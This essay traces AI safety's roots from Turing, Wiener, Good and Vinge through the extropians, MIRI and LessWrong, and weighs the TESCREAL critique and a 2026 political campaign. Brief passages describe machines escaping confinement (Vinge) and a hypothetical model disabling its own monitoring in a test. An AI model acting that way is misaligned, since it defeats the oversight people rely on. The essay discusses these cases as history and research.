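# How the Rationalist Origins of AI Safety Are Used in Disputes About the Field

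## Where the AI safety field came from

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence. Part of the field grew out of the rationalist community, an internet movement that formed around the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the website LessWrong. Critics cite this origin to discredit the field, rationalists cite it as proof of their foresight, and people at AI companies often play it down. In 2026 the US government and its allies began citing it too. The history they all draw on goes back about 75 years.

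The phrase "AI safety" has two senses, and some of the dispute comes from people switching between them. The broad sense covers any harm from an AI system, including a biased hiring tool or a self-driving car that hits someone. *Timeline of AI safety*, a secondary chronology, defines the field about that broadly, as the effort to reduce risks from AI. The narrow sense covers only catastrophic harm from advanced AI. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls this "AI existential safety" and limits it to risks that are morally comparable to human extinction or worse. The field has rationalist origins only in this narrow sense, since work such as testing car software has a different history.

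### Four early warnings

The idea that machines might escape human control is much older than the rationalists. Around 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human abilities and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, an idea he credited to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler.

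Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worked the problem out in more detail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He started from checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that such a machine could be dangerous without being cleverer than people in general if it acted faster than they could follow, because they would understand the mistake only after the damage. He also warned that a machine pursues the goal it is given, even if its owner meant something else. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy, and a machine trained on war games could choose a strategy that won on points but lost the country. Wiener concluded that before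 starting a machine they could not stop in time, people had to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the idea of an "intelligence explosion". If a machine could outdo any human at every intellectual task, it could also design better machines than humans could, and its successors would pull further and further ahead. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote that proviso as a warning, but *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) was also a call to hurry, since it opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early.

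The computer scientist and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge took up Good's argument at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 and complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used "the Singularity" for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence arrives and old ways of predicting the future fail. He wrote that he would be surprised if this came before 2005 or after 2030, and he listed human extinction as one possible result. He considered two safeguards, confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. He argued that a confined machine that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way out, and that rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able, so competition would favour versions without them. Because of the same competition, he did not think even frightened governments could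 stop the research, but he thought people could still influence the starting conditions.

The four drew different practical lessons. None of them set up an organisation to work on the problem; the people who did so met on a mailing list.

### From the extropians to the Singularity Institute

Transhumanists want to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the movement, wrote about its history in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of *Extropy Magazine* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. Its politics were libertarian at first. Bostrom thought its "extropians" email list was perhaps its most important product, and remembered the economist Robin Hanson and the programmer Hal Finney among the more thoughtful regulars. *A double feature on the Extropians*,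 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members.

Several people who became important later were already talking to one another on the list. In February 1998, Bostrom invited its readers to join a new body that aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline (*Announcement: World Transhumanist Association*, 1998). That September, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the singularity with Vinge on the list. Yudkowsky, who had just turned 19, also took part.

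At this stage Yudkowsky wanted the Singularity to come soon. Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), posted to the list on 1 January 2000, proposed reaching it through open-source AI development, with a target date of 2010 if work began promptly. A month later a new mailing list, SL4, opened for discussion of superintelligent AI and similarly extreme prospects. On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

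The institute began as a project to build advanced AI. MIRI openly states that its founding goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose on its tax forms for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly", Yudkowsky meant benevolent and acting, on the whole, for humanity's benefit. In 2001 he sent out a notice of the institute's tax-exempt status, which the nanotechnology group Foresight Institute posted as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The notice described the institute's long-term purpose, which was to "directly implement" the Singularity, and mentioned a plan to make the case for Friendly AI to other AI projects.

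It is harder to date the change of aim from building AI to making it safe. MIRI places Yudkowsky's change of mind between 2000 and 2003, when he concluded that a superintelligence would not automatically share human values. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant who had joined the extropians list in the late 1990s remembers the same argument on SL4, but admits to being unsure about dates. Burden and colleagues consider the timing unclear. The institute's formal mission changed more slowly than its founder's opinions. In 2007 the institute still aimed at "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and in 2008 it helped to start OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. Even its 2013 mission statement allowed for building a smarter-than-human system "as necessary". The change looks to me more like a gradual shift over a decade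 than a single change of direction.

Sources also disagree about when the institute took its present name. Burden and colleagues give 2012, and *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives 2012 in its summary but 30 January 2013 in its dated entries. The later date is right, because MIRI (2013) announced the new name that day. The earlier year may come from a deal described in the announcement. In December 2012 the institute sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate company called Singularity University and agreed to give up its similar name.

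The institute's early money came from technology investors. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, backed a $100,000 matching campaign in the winter of 2005–2006 and then joined the board of advisors. Five years later, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, helped match donations of up to $125,000. Meanwhile, Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including AI, and other large questions about the future. In 2003, Bostrom had published a thought experiment in which a superintelligence told to make paperclips devotes the whole Earth to making them.

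### Rationalists and effective altruists

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community* lists Bostrom and Yudkowsky among its early contributors. Yudkowsky wrote there at length about probability, evidence, common errors in thinking, morality and AI, and in February 2009 he used those posts to start his own site, LessWrong. The people who gathered around it are the rationalists, who are unrelated to the philosophical school of Descartes. They share an interest in reasoning better, usually with the help of probability theory and research on cognitive bias, and a set of references that includes Yudkowsky's essays, known as the Sequences, and a long Harry Potter fan fiction that he began in 2010.

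AI was part of the rationalist project from the start. MIRI describes the blog posts as part of Yudkowsky's effort to build the field. The former SL4 member recalls that this effort seemed necessary because many on the list accepted that AI would be dangerous but reasoned too badly to help. LessWrong then gave MIRI recruits, and the Harry Potter fan fiction brought it donors. When MIRI asked its larger donors of 2013 how they had first come across the institute, four named the story. Still, many people read LessWrong for other reasons, and being a rationalist does not commit anyone to a particular view of AI.

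Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It began separately from rationalism, partly with GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund analysts started in 2007, and partly with a group of Oxford philosophers who in 2009 began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. Both focused mainly on global poverty. Rationalists typically ask how to tell whether a belief is true, while effective altruists ask where the next dollar or working year would help most. People interested in one question are often interested in the other, and many belong to both groups.

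The two groups were in contact by 2010, when GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* reported that readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Its writer knew the subject only from the two blogs and from talking to the institute's president, but found the community interesting because so many in it thought critically about how to do as much good as possible. The contact did not lead to agreement, and in 2012 GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong.

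Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics, strengthened the connection. It became influential among effective altruists during the 2010s. If it is right, preventing human extinction matters enormously, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Many effective altruists reject longtermism, or accept it and still give to malaria charities. People can also worry about AI without being longtermists. Someone who expects dangerous systems within twenty years can fear for people already alive. Critics have since grouped these movements with transhumanism and others under the acronym TESCREAL.

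### After *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), published by a university press, gathered the arguments of the previous fifteen years into one volume. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. Its timing was good, because neural networks had begun to improve quickly around 2012 and AI no longer seemed dormant. Burden and colleagues write that attention from both the book and the boom in neural networks drew research talent and funding to the field, though they say only that the book's publicity by itself "may have contributed".

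The newcomers were often professional AI researchers. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, brought academics and company researchers together in Puerto Rico, and an open letter on keeping AI beneficial followed. Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI that December. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which recast the subject as practical questions about machine-learning systems, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from breaking things. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year. By then OpenAI's safety work was growing, and DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, had its own safety researchers.

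The large donor of this period was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of GiveWell and spent mainly the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It made AI safety a focus area in 2016. That year it gave MIRI a first general grant of $500,000, despite "strong reservations about the technical research" it had reviewed. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million. By July 2022 its support for MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. EA money thus reached the oldest rationalist organisation, but the OpenAI grant alone was about twice MIRI's total from the foundation over those years. The former SL4 member describes the change as EA having "started to eat AI safety".

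AI companies then outgrew the charities. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Within a year, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries signed a declaration, and the British and American governments were setting up AI safety institutes.

### Three separate questions

People who argue about this history tend to treat three questions as one: who had the ideas first, who built the field, and whether either answer is evidence for or against the ideas.

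Some claims about the field's origins are about who had an idea first. A disputant might say, "Yudkowsky was warning about this while professors were still dismissing it." Dated documents can test that claim if the speaker specifies which idea "this" refers to. Norbert Wiener described the problem of giving a machine the wrong goal in 1960, and I. J. Good described runaway self-improvement in 1965. A research programme on how to give a superintelligence the right values is a separate idea with its own date. In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, Jonah Sinick was struck by how closely the paper matched the site's themes. His surprise suggests that Wiener wasn't widely read there at the time.

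Causal claims, such as "Without LessWrong there would be no Anthropic," answer the second question. Being first does not establish a causal claim, since a person can publish an idea decades early without starting anything. Testing one requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, including whether somebody else would have filled the gap. The legal scholar Richard Posner, for instance, discussed the dangers of advanced AI in a 2004 book on catastrophe, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. MIRI makes both a priority claim and a causal claim in one sentence of its own history, calling itself the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence as a technical problem and crediting itself with a central role in building the field. Either claim could be true while the other is exaggerated.

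Origin arguments concern the third question. People who make them use an idea's origin to judge how far anyone should believe it, as in "This all started on a message board for people who want to freeze their heads, so ministers should ignore it." In a friendly version, people conclude that a founder's conclusions are true because the founder is brilliant. Both versions need a further premise about how an idea's source affects its reliability, and the chronology can't establish that premise.

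## AI ethics critics: the origins as a reason for distrust

The best-known argument against AI safety based on its origins comes from "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in the online journal *First Monday*. Gebru is a computer scientist who studies bias in AI systems and says that Google fired her over her concerns about language models. Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movements the paper is about, often working on AI safety, and then turned against them. The paper came out about two years before the US government began using the field's origins for its own purposes.

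TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism is the transhumanism of the extropians mailing list, singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists hope to settle space and eventually re-engineer the universe. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation, Torres explains that the acronym began as a convenience, because a draft that listed the movements after every name had become unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, had ties to nearly all seven.

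### The argument and its evidence

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper of the same name, Jaiswal (2025) reports that the two drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

Gebru and Torres's first premise is that all seven ideologies in the bundle share "a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics". First-wave eugenicists, starting with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by influencing who had children. A second wave hoped to use genetic engineering and later technologies, which might change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres argue that first-wave eugenicists developed transhumanism and that the other six ideologies are closely tied to it.

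The second premise is that the groups share members. Torres's main example is Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects a singularity, helped found longtermism and ran an institute that shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru adds that people from the different groups go to the same conferences. Mailing-list archives and grant records make the overlap easy to confirm for central figures, but it is much less clear for the many people who arrived later through a single book or a student society.

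Gebru and Torres then argue that the attitudes of the first wave survived along with its ideas. Their evidence is largely statements by prominent people. In the mid-1990s Bostrom sent the extropians list an email that asserted Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reported his apology, and also that he had once listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent ones. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, Torres criticized the apology for leaving it to others to debate whether genes play any role in differences between groups. Gebru and Torres also point to approving citations of Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ, and to a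 general preoccupation with intelligence.

These examples establish that several leading figures held or tolerated such views. Gebru and Torres go further and call the attitudes "pervasive". Quotations can't show how common the attitudes are without some comparison, for instance with other Oxford philosophers or other Silicon Valley engineers. The claim that the attitudes descend from the first wave also requires evidence of how they were passed on, because people can pick up prejudice about race and intelligence almost anywhere.

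The fourth premise concerns influence. Torres told Justin Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive explains what most companies do, but at most about half of what the AI companies do. According to Torres, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg had a long history in the movement before they co-founded DeepMind, and they did so because they expected superintelligence to be the turning point of human history. Torres makes similar claims about OpenAI and Anthropic. Jaiswal's summary adds that rich backers, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle's causes. Whether the companies would have existed anyway is a separate causal question.

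Gebru and Torres conclude from this that the language of safety helps companies escape accountability. In their view, a firm that says it is protecting humanity from a future machine can call itself an AI safety organisation while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Gebru gave two examples in the Truthdig conversation. By her account, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton was asked on CNN about Gebru's concerns over language models and said they were minuscule compared with his own. And while OpenAI's leaders were talking about superintelligence, workers in Kenya were filtering ChatGPT's worst outputs, and one of them said he had lost his family because of five months of this work.

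The paper also makes an engineering objection, which may be its best argument. Engineers test a bridge or a diagnostic program against a specified use. They cannot adequately test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can say in advance what it should and should not be used for. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build well-defined systems with a limited scope.

That objection would be just as strong if the AI companies had no rationalist origins. The same is true of the complaint about the workers in Kenya, which depends on how their employer treated them. The origins add a possible motive for what the companies do, and they give readers a reason to distrust the people who warn about AI before looking at the warnings.

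### From Julian Huxley to LessWrong

One line of intellectual descent runs from the biologist Julian Huxley through modern transhumanism to the rationalists. Much of the premise about the field's ancestry depends on this line, so it is worth checking.

Historians have good evidence of Julian Huxley's ties to both eugenics and transhumanism. He named transhumanism before serving as president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia, whose dataset on the seven ideologies follows Gebru and Torres's paper, dates the word to 1957. An essay from the University of Fribourg places him among the key figures at "Man and His Future", a 1962 London symposium where scientists discussed how biological research might enhance or destroy human life. Ingrid Dunér has since written a scholarly book about him, *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*.

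Yudkowsky's path from the extropians list to LessWrong is even better documented, in dated messages and announcements that nobody involved disputes.

The gap is between Huxley and the transhumanist movement, which Globaia says began in the late 1980s, thirty years after Huxley used the word "transhumanism." Bostrom's 2005 history of transhumanism names Huxley as the word's probable first user, but transhumanists could have claimed him as a forerunner in hindsight without having learned anything from him. Early issues of *Extropy* that cited Huxley, or letters in which Max More described reading him, would be much better evidence. Anyone claiming a line of influence would also need to explain the difference between first-wave eugenicists, who wanted to manage the reproduction of whole populations, and the early Extropians, who were libertarians and wanted the state to leave them alone.

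Torres answers that transhumanism is a form of eugenics whatever its founders read. Torres notes that philosophers already speak of "liberal eugenics", in which individuals make the choices instead of governments, and doubts that such a programme would stay liberal in practice. This is a better argument than the genealogical one. If someone proposes selecting embryos for intelligence, critics can object to the proposal itself without invoking Huxley. But that objection applies to people who support the proposal, and many people who worry about AI have no view on embryo selection.

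The family tree is also wrong about effective altruism (EA), which did not descend from rationalism. In the Truthdig conversation, Torres describes EA as roughly what happens when rationalists turn from optimising their reasoning to optimising their morality, but GiveWell was already operating before LessWrong existed. The two movements do overlap, because they influenced each other a great deal afterwards.

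The fear of uncontrollable machines also has roots outside the Extropian and rationalist movements. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, itself critical of the field, goes back to Norbert Wiener, who belonged to neither movement and warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate people. Tracing the people who now work on AI risk back to these movements therefore doesn't establish where the idea came from.

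### Shared assumptions and shared beliefs

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan criticizes the label on different grounds but grants that it describes something real. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research because he expects the current course to end in human extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that there is nothing unique about human minds, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI will do much to shape it, and that our descendants can and should spread across the stars.

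Brennan compares this with explaining American politics to a medieval peasant. The peasant would quickly notice what Republicans and Democrats have in common, such as voting and the right to criticise rulers, and "liberal democracy" is a useful name for it. But no one would use that name to predict what a given Republican thinks about taxes. Brennan complains that Torres does something like this with TESCREAL, treating anyone who accepts one of the ideas as if they accepted the rest. An effective altruist can believe AI is dangerous and still reject transhumanism, and many people who build AI have never heard of any of the seven ideas.

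Brennan also doubts that the bundle leads people to do terrible things. Torres emphasizes thought experiments, including Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for fifty years is better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that discussing repugnant cases is part of a moral philosopher's job and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these ones. The obvious counterexample is Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in fraud. Brennan responds that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that every large movement contains people who do wrong.

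Gebru and Torres can reply that they never claimed everyone shares all these beliefs. Jaiswal quotes their statement that these ideologies drive the race to general AI "even though not everyone associated with the goal" subscribes to them. They are criticising the assumptions that Brennan concedes. Someone who rejects liberal democracy can criticise it as a whole without caring how the two parties differ, and Gebru regards utopian and apocalyptic talk about AI as two sides of the same coin. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue in which the paper appeared, told Hendrix that she refuses to debate on those terms. She would rather apply AI to particular problems, such as diagnosing a disease, than pick between grand visions.

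This is a good reply, but if the bundle is only a set of background assumptions, one person's attitudes don't transfer to others who share those assumptions. A Democrat isn't answerable for a Republican's remarks about immigrants just because both accept the assumptions of liberal democracy. Likewise, a researcher who shares Bostrom's expectation of superintelligence isn't answerable for his email. The broad version of the label covers nearly everyone who takes general AI seriously, while the charge of inherited racism needs a much narrower group, so it is hard to see how the critics can keep both. The label may also misdescribe the history by merging groups that opposed each other, but that is a separate question.

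### A study of the community itself

The same issue of *First Monday* included a different kind of criticism, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton. They asked how the AI safety community, in the narrow sense of "safety", develops and sustains itself. Ahmed had met its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and thought of them as tightly knit but marginal. She told Hendrix that the study began in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was about to make the community less marginal.

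The researchers started with the grants of his FTX Future Fund and asked who did this work. They then examined four sites: the community's web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. For career advice, they looked particularly at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that ranks causes by importance, tractability and neglect and runs a job board to match. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a 2026 proposal for research standards, calls the study an ethnography. In a companion project, which Princeton CITP also describes, Ahmed's group looked at what people who work on alignment do all day.

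Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined student to show how the sites are connected. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, moves on to the forums and takes a job building language models at a technology company, while still reading safety research on the forums in the evenings. After a few years, nearly everything the student knows about AI risk comes from one community, as do most of the people who could correct the student's mistakes.

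Ahmed and colleagues' central claim is that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. This claim is much narrower than the one in "The TESCREAL Bundle". It doesn't depend on eugenicist ancestors, and the critics' opponents could accept most of it. Ahmed and colleagues add that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims, so their account isn't purely descriptive. But they propose to examine how people produce claims today, which readers can observe, and they mostly set aside the distant past.

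Ahmed is less restrained in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* than in her paper. She says eugenicist arguments are easy to find in *Superintelligence* and compares the building of the field to the way race scientists set up journals to make their subject respectable. She also says that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, that some were neither effective altruists nor longtermists, and that several told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all the ideas. These remarks fit her paper's picture of a community that shapes what its members believe much better than a picture of people carrying an inherited ideology.

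### When the source of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is judging a belief true or false merely by where it came from. Galton, for example, coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced correlation and regression into statistics. Sociologists use regression to measure racial discrimination in hiring. The method's origin doesn't make their results less reliable, because later statisticians have checked the mathematics.

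A crude version of the argument against AI safety is that eugenicists developed transhumanism and transhumanists started worrying about AI, so the worry is baseless. This is the genetic fallacy. Whether people could switch off a machine more capable than themselves depends on the machine and the precautions, not on what Huxley believed in 1957. Gebru and Torres don't make the argument this crudely, but readers who encounter it second-hand often conclude that the worry is baseless.

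A belief's origins are sometimes good evidence, though, as when people would have formed the belief whether or not it was true. Suppose a student thinks it 10% likely that advanced AI will escape human control, joins a reading group, and finds that everyone there is convinced it will. If such groups end up convinced 80% of the time whether or not the danger is real, the group's conviction is no evidence either way, and the student should stay at 10%. If they end up convinced 80% of the time when the danger is real but only 40% of the time when it isn't, the group's conviction doubles the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, and the student should move to about 18%. An origin of the first kind removes the support the belief seemed to have, but it doesn't show that the belief is false, since the student should still think it 10% likely.

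The question is how far the community's beliefs respond to evidence. Gebru calls the movement a secular religion, which would imply that they respond very little. Some of the record supports her. Ahmed wonders what people who expect catastrophe or utopia within three to five years will say if neither arrives, and complains that leading figures never have to discuss the consequences of being wrong. But Yudkowsky began by trying to hasten superintelligence and reasoned his way to fearing it, contrary to the hopes of the movement he came from. Ahmed also says that many sceptics on the fringes of the community became worried after seeing what ChatGPT could do, which means they were responding to evidence, even if they misread it.

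People who reach the same conclusion from outside the bundle are especially informative. Gebru says that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in machine learning, were not part of it. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and links Hinton's to his former student Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. She may be right, but if insiders' agreement is treated as ideology and outsiders' agreement as a sign that the ideology has spread, no one's agreement could count in favour of the conclusion. Gebru would need to show that the two men's reasons were bad, which requires an argument about AI rather than about origins. Social pressure can also lead people to dismiss a danger, and it is no more reliable in that direction. Gebru recalls that a decade earlier many people in the field laughed at Musk's warnings.

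Origins also matter when readers have to trust a claim they can't check. Suppose ten advisers each tell a minister there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI by 2040. The minister can't check the figure and has to judge the advisers instead. Their agreement adds support to the figure if they worked it out separately from different evidence, but it is worth little more than one adviser's opinion if all ten learned the subject on the same forums and hope for grants from the same foundation.

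*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits a study by Ahmed and colleagues with showing how heavily the AI safety community relies on trust and reputation, and how much influence a fairly small group has on policy. Ahmed told Overthink that the community now has its own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, which supply figures to journalists and officials. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a related worry, that researchers who built their own intellectual world outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its problems. These concerns are a reason to want a second opinion on the 10% figure from outside the community, but they don't show that it is wrong.

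The critics' own work is open to a similar objection. Burrell and her co-editor Jacob Metcalf assembled their issue from work that had trouble finding a publisher, and the contributors reviewed one another's papers. Metcalf told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found some of this work too negative about the computing community or too ready to generalise about people. He attributed those reactions to pressure against naming power. He may be right, but a reader who discounts agreement on LessWrong because its members vouch for each other has to discount this issue somewhat too.

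The easier a claim is to check, the less readers need to trust the person making it. If a safety researcher reports that a model disabled its own monitoring during a test, and publishes the setup, a hostile laboratory can repeat the test. After that, the researcher's social ties hardly matter. Forecasts about 2040 can't be checked this way, so a community's habits deserve the most attention when readers judge its forecasts.

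In a third case, people disagree about what deserves attention first. Hinton once told *Rolling Stone* that digital minds replacing us would be "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". That claim combines a factual judgment about how likely such a replacement is with a value judgment about how to weigh a possible disaster for everyone against present harm to some. The field's origins are weak evidence about the factual judgment, but it is reasonable to ask who made the value judgment and who had no part in it.

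The results show up in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers say which dangers will make them stop or add safeguards. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), a November paper on anti-Black racism and AI safety, reports that these frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain no trigger for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing, jobs or the courts, though the paper names two exceptions, from Nvidia and Cohere. A group with different members might well have written a different list of dangers.

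Brennan would answer that the quarrel is still mostly factual, since anyone who thought AI might kill everyone within thirty years would put that first, whatever their values. This argument has some merit, but it doesn't explain why a framework can't include both kinds of trigger, as Nvidia's does. Even where the agenda is the issue, the useful evidence is about who writes the rules and who pays those people now. Their movement's relationship to a 1950s eugenicist is very indirect evidence of that.

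### How the lineage has spread

By 2025, authors could cite the lineage in passing. *What We Do Not Know* (2025), a paper on the use of GPT in business and management, lists Torres's essay on longtermism and eugenics among its references. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* presents the seven ideologies to general readers. In *TESCREAL*, an entry for a reference work, Torres now dates the movement itself to the early 1990s, with "roots" in eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. The evidence supports "roots" better than the stricter term "genealogy". The entry summarises the 2024 paper, so the two are not independent sources for the lineage.

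*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) shows how the criticism can change when others cite it. The researchers surveyed 93 people working in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why the field so seldom studies human beings. Their history of the field includes one sentence reporting that scholars have criticised its ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism for producing ideological sameness and excluding other voices. The sentence cites both *First Monday* papers but leaves out eugenics, so its point is closer to Ahmed's than to Gebru and Torres's. The study's data concern research methods and don't test this criticism, although they do show that technical researchers value studies of people less and collaborate across disciplines less often.

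*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* likewise takes its description of the community from Ahmed and colleagues, and proposes a code in response. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly and document how others have tried to break their results. The group could remain close-knit, but outsiders would be able to challenge its work. This remedy would work equally well whether or not the group's intellectual ancestors were eugenicists.

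*Whose Safety?* is the most substantial of the recent papers and contains new evidence. Silva and Oduro analysed 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences had accepted between 2020 and 2025, using language models to sort them by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers in 2025. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, against 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

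The paper acknowledges a problem with that last figure. Its definitions normally classify work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper on how chatbots treat Black users would rarely have counted as safety. A second count avoids most of this problem. Of all 254 papers in either category that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of the others had found that safety techniques, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English, yet they were still published as ethics. This count documents the gap between safety research and work on racial harm better than anything in the earlier papers.

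Silva and Oduro don't establish why safety research neglects anti-Black racism. They take the eugenics lineage from Gebru and Torres and infer from it that the neglect "is not an accident". But they coded only ethics and safety papers for race, leaving out the ordinary machine-learning papers that make up most of the collection. If papers on image compression and robot control ignore race just as thoroughly, then safety researchers are behaving like other computer scientists, and the eugenics lineage doesn't explain the neglect.

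Another of their results fits poorly with the claim that a movement's visions of apocalypse shaped the field. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, are about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, while nearly three-quarters are about interpreting models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave. Concern about catastrophe may motivate some of that work, and some writing on catastrophe appears on forums instead of at conferences, so the figure isn't decisive. But the number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, and titles and abstracts don't show how many of the new authors had any connection with the rationalists.

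## The 2026 political campaign: the origins as evidence of a plot

Gebru and Torres had used the field's origins to attack the race to build general AI, and in September 2026 the Trump administration and its allies used much of the same history to defend that race. They claimed that a small, rich movement had stirred up fear of AI to control the technology. They usually named effective altruism (EA) rather than the rationalists, perhaps because Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud had made EA better known.

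Similar charges had appeared earlier. Around the start of 2024, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* described "a small army" of effective altruists shaping how Washington approached AI. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner investigated a nonprofit linked to effective altruism that had placed fellows in government offices.

### From a resignation to a White House memo

On the evening of 8 September, a 27-year-old British researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. The post had more than 100 million views within a day. According to the software engineer Ian Duncan in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on the research that makes large models capable, and he left two months before his shares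 vested.

Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A Hindustan Times profile of Coxon, *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, tied the story to the field's origins by reporting that he had spent his young adulthood among London's rationalists.

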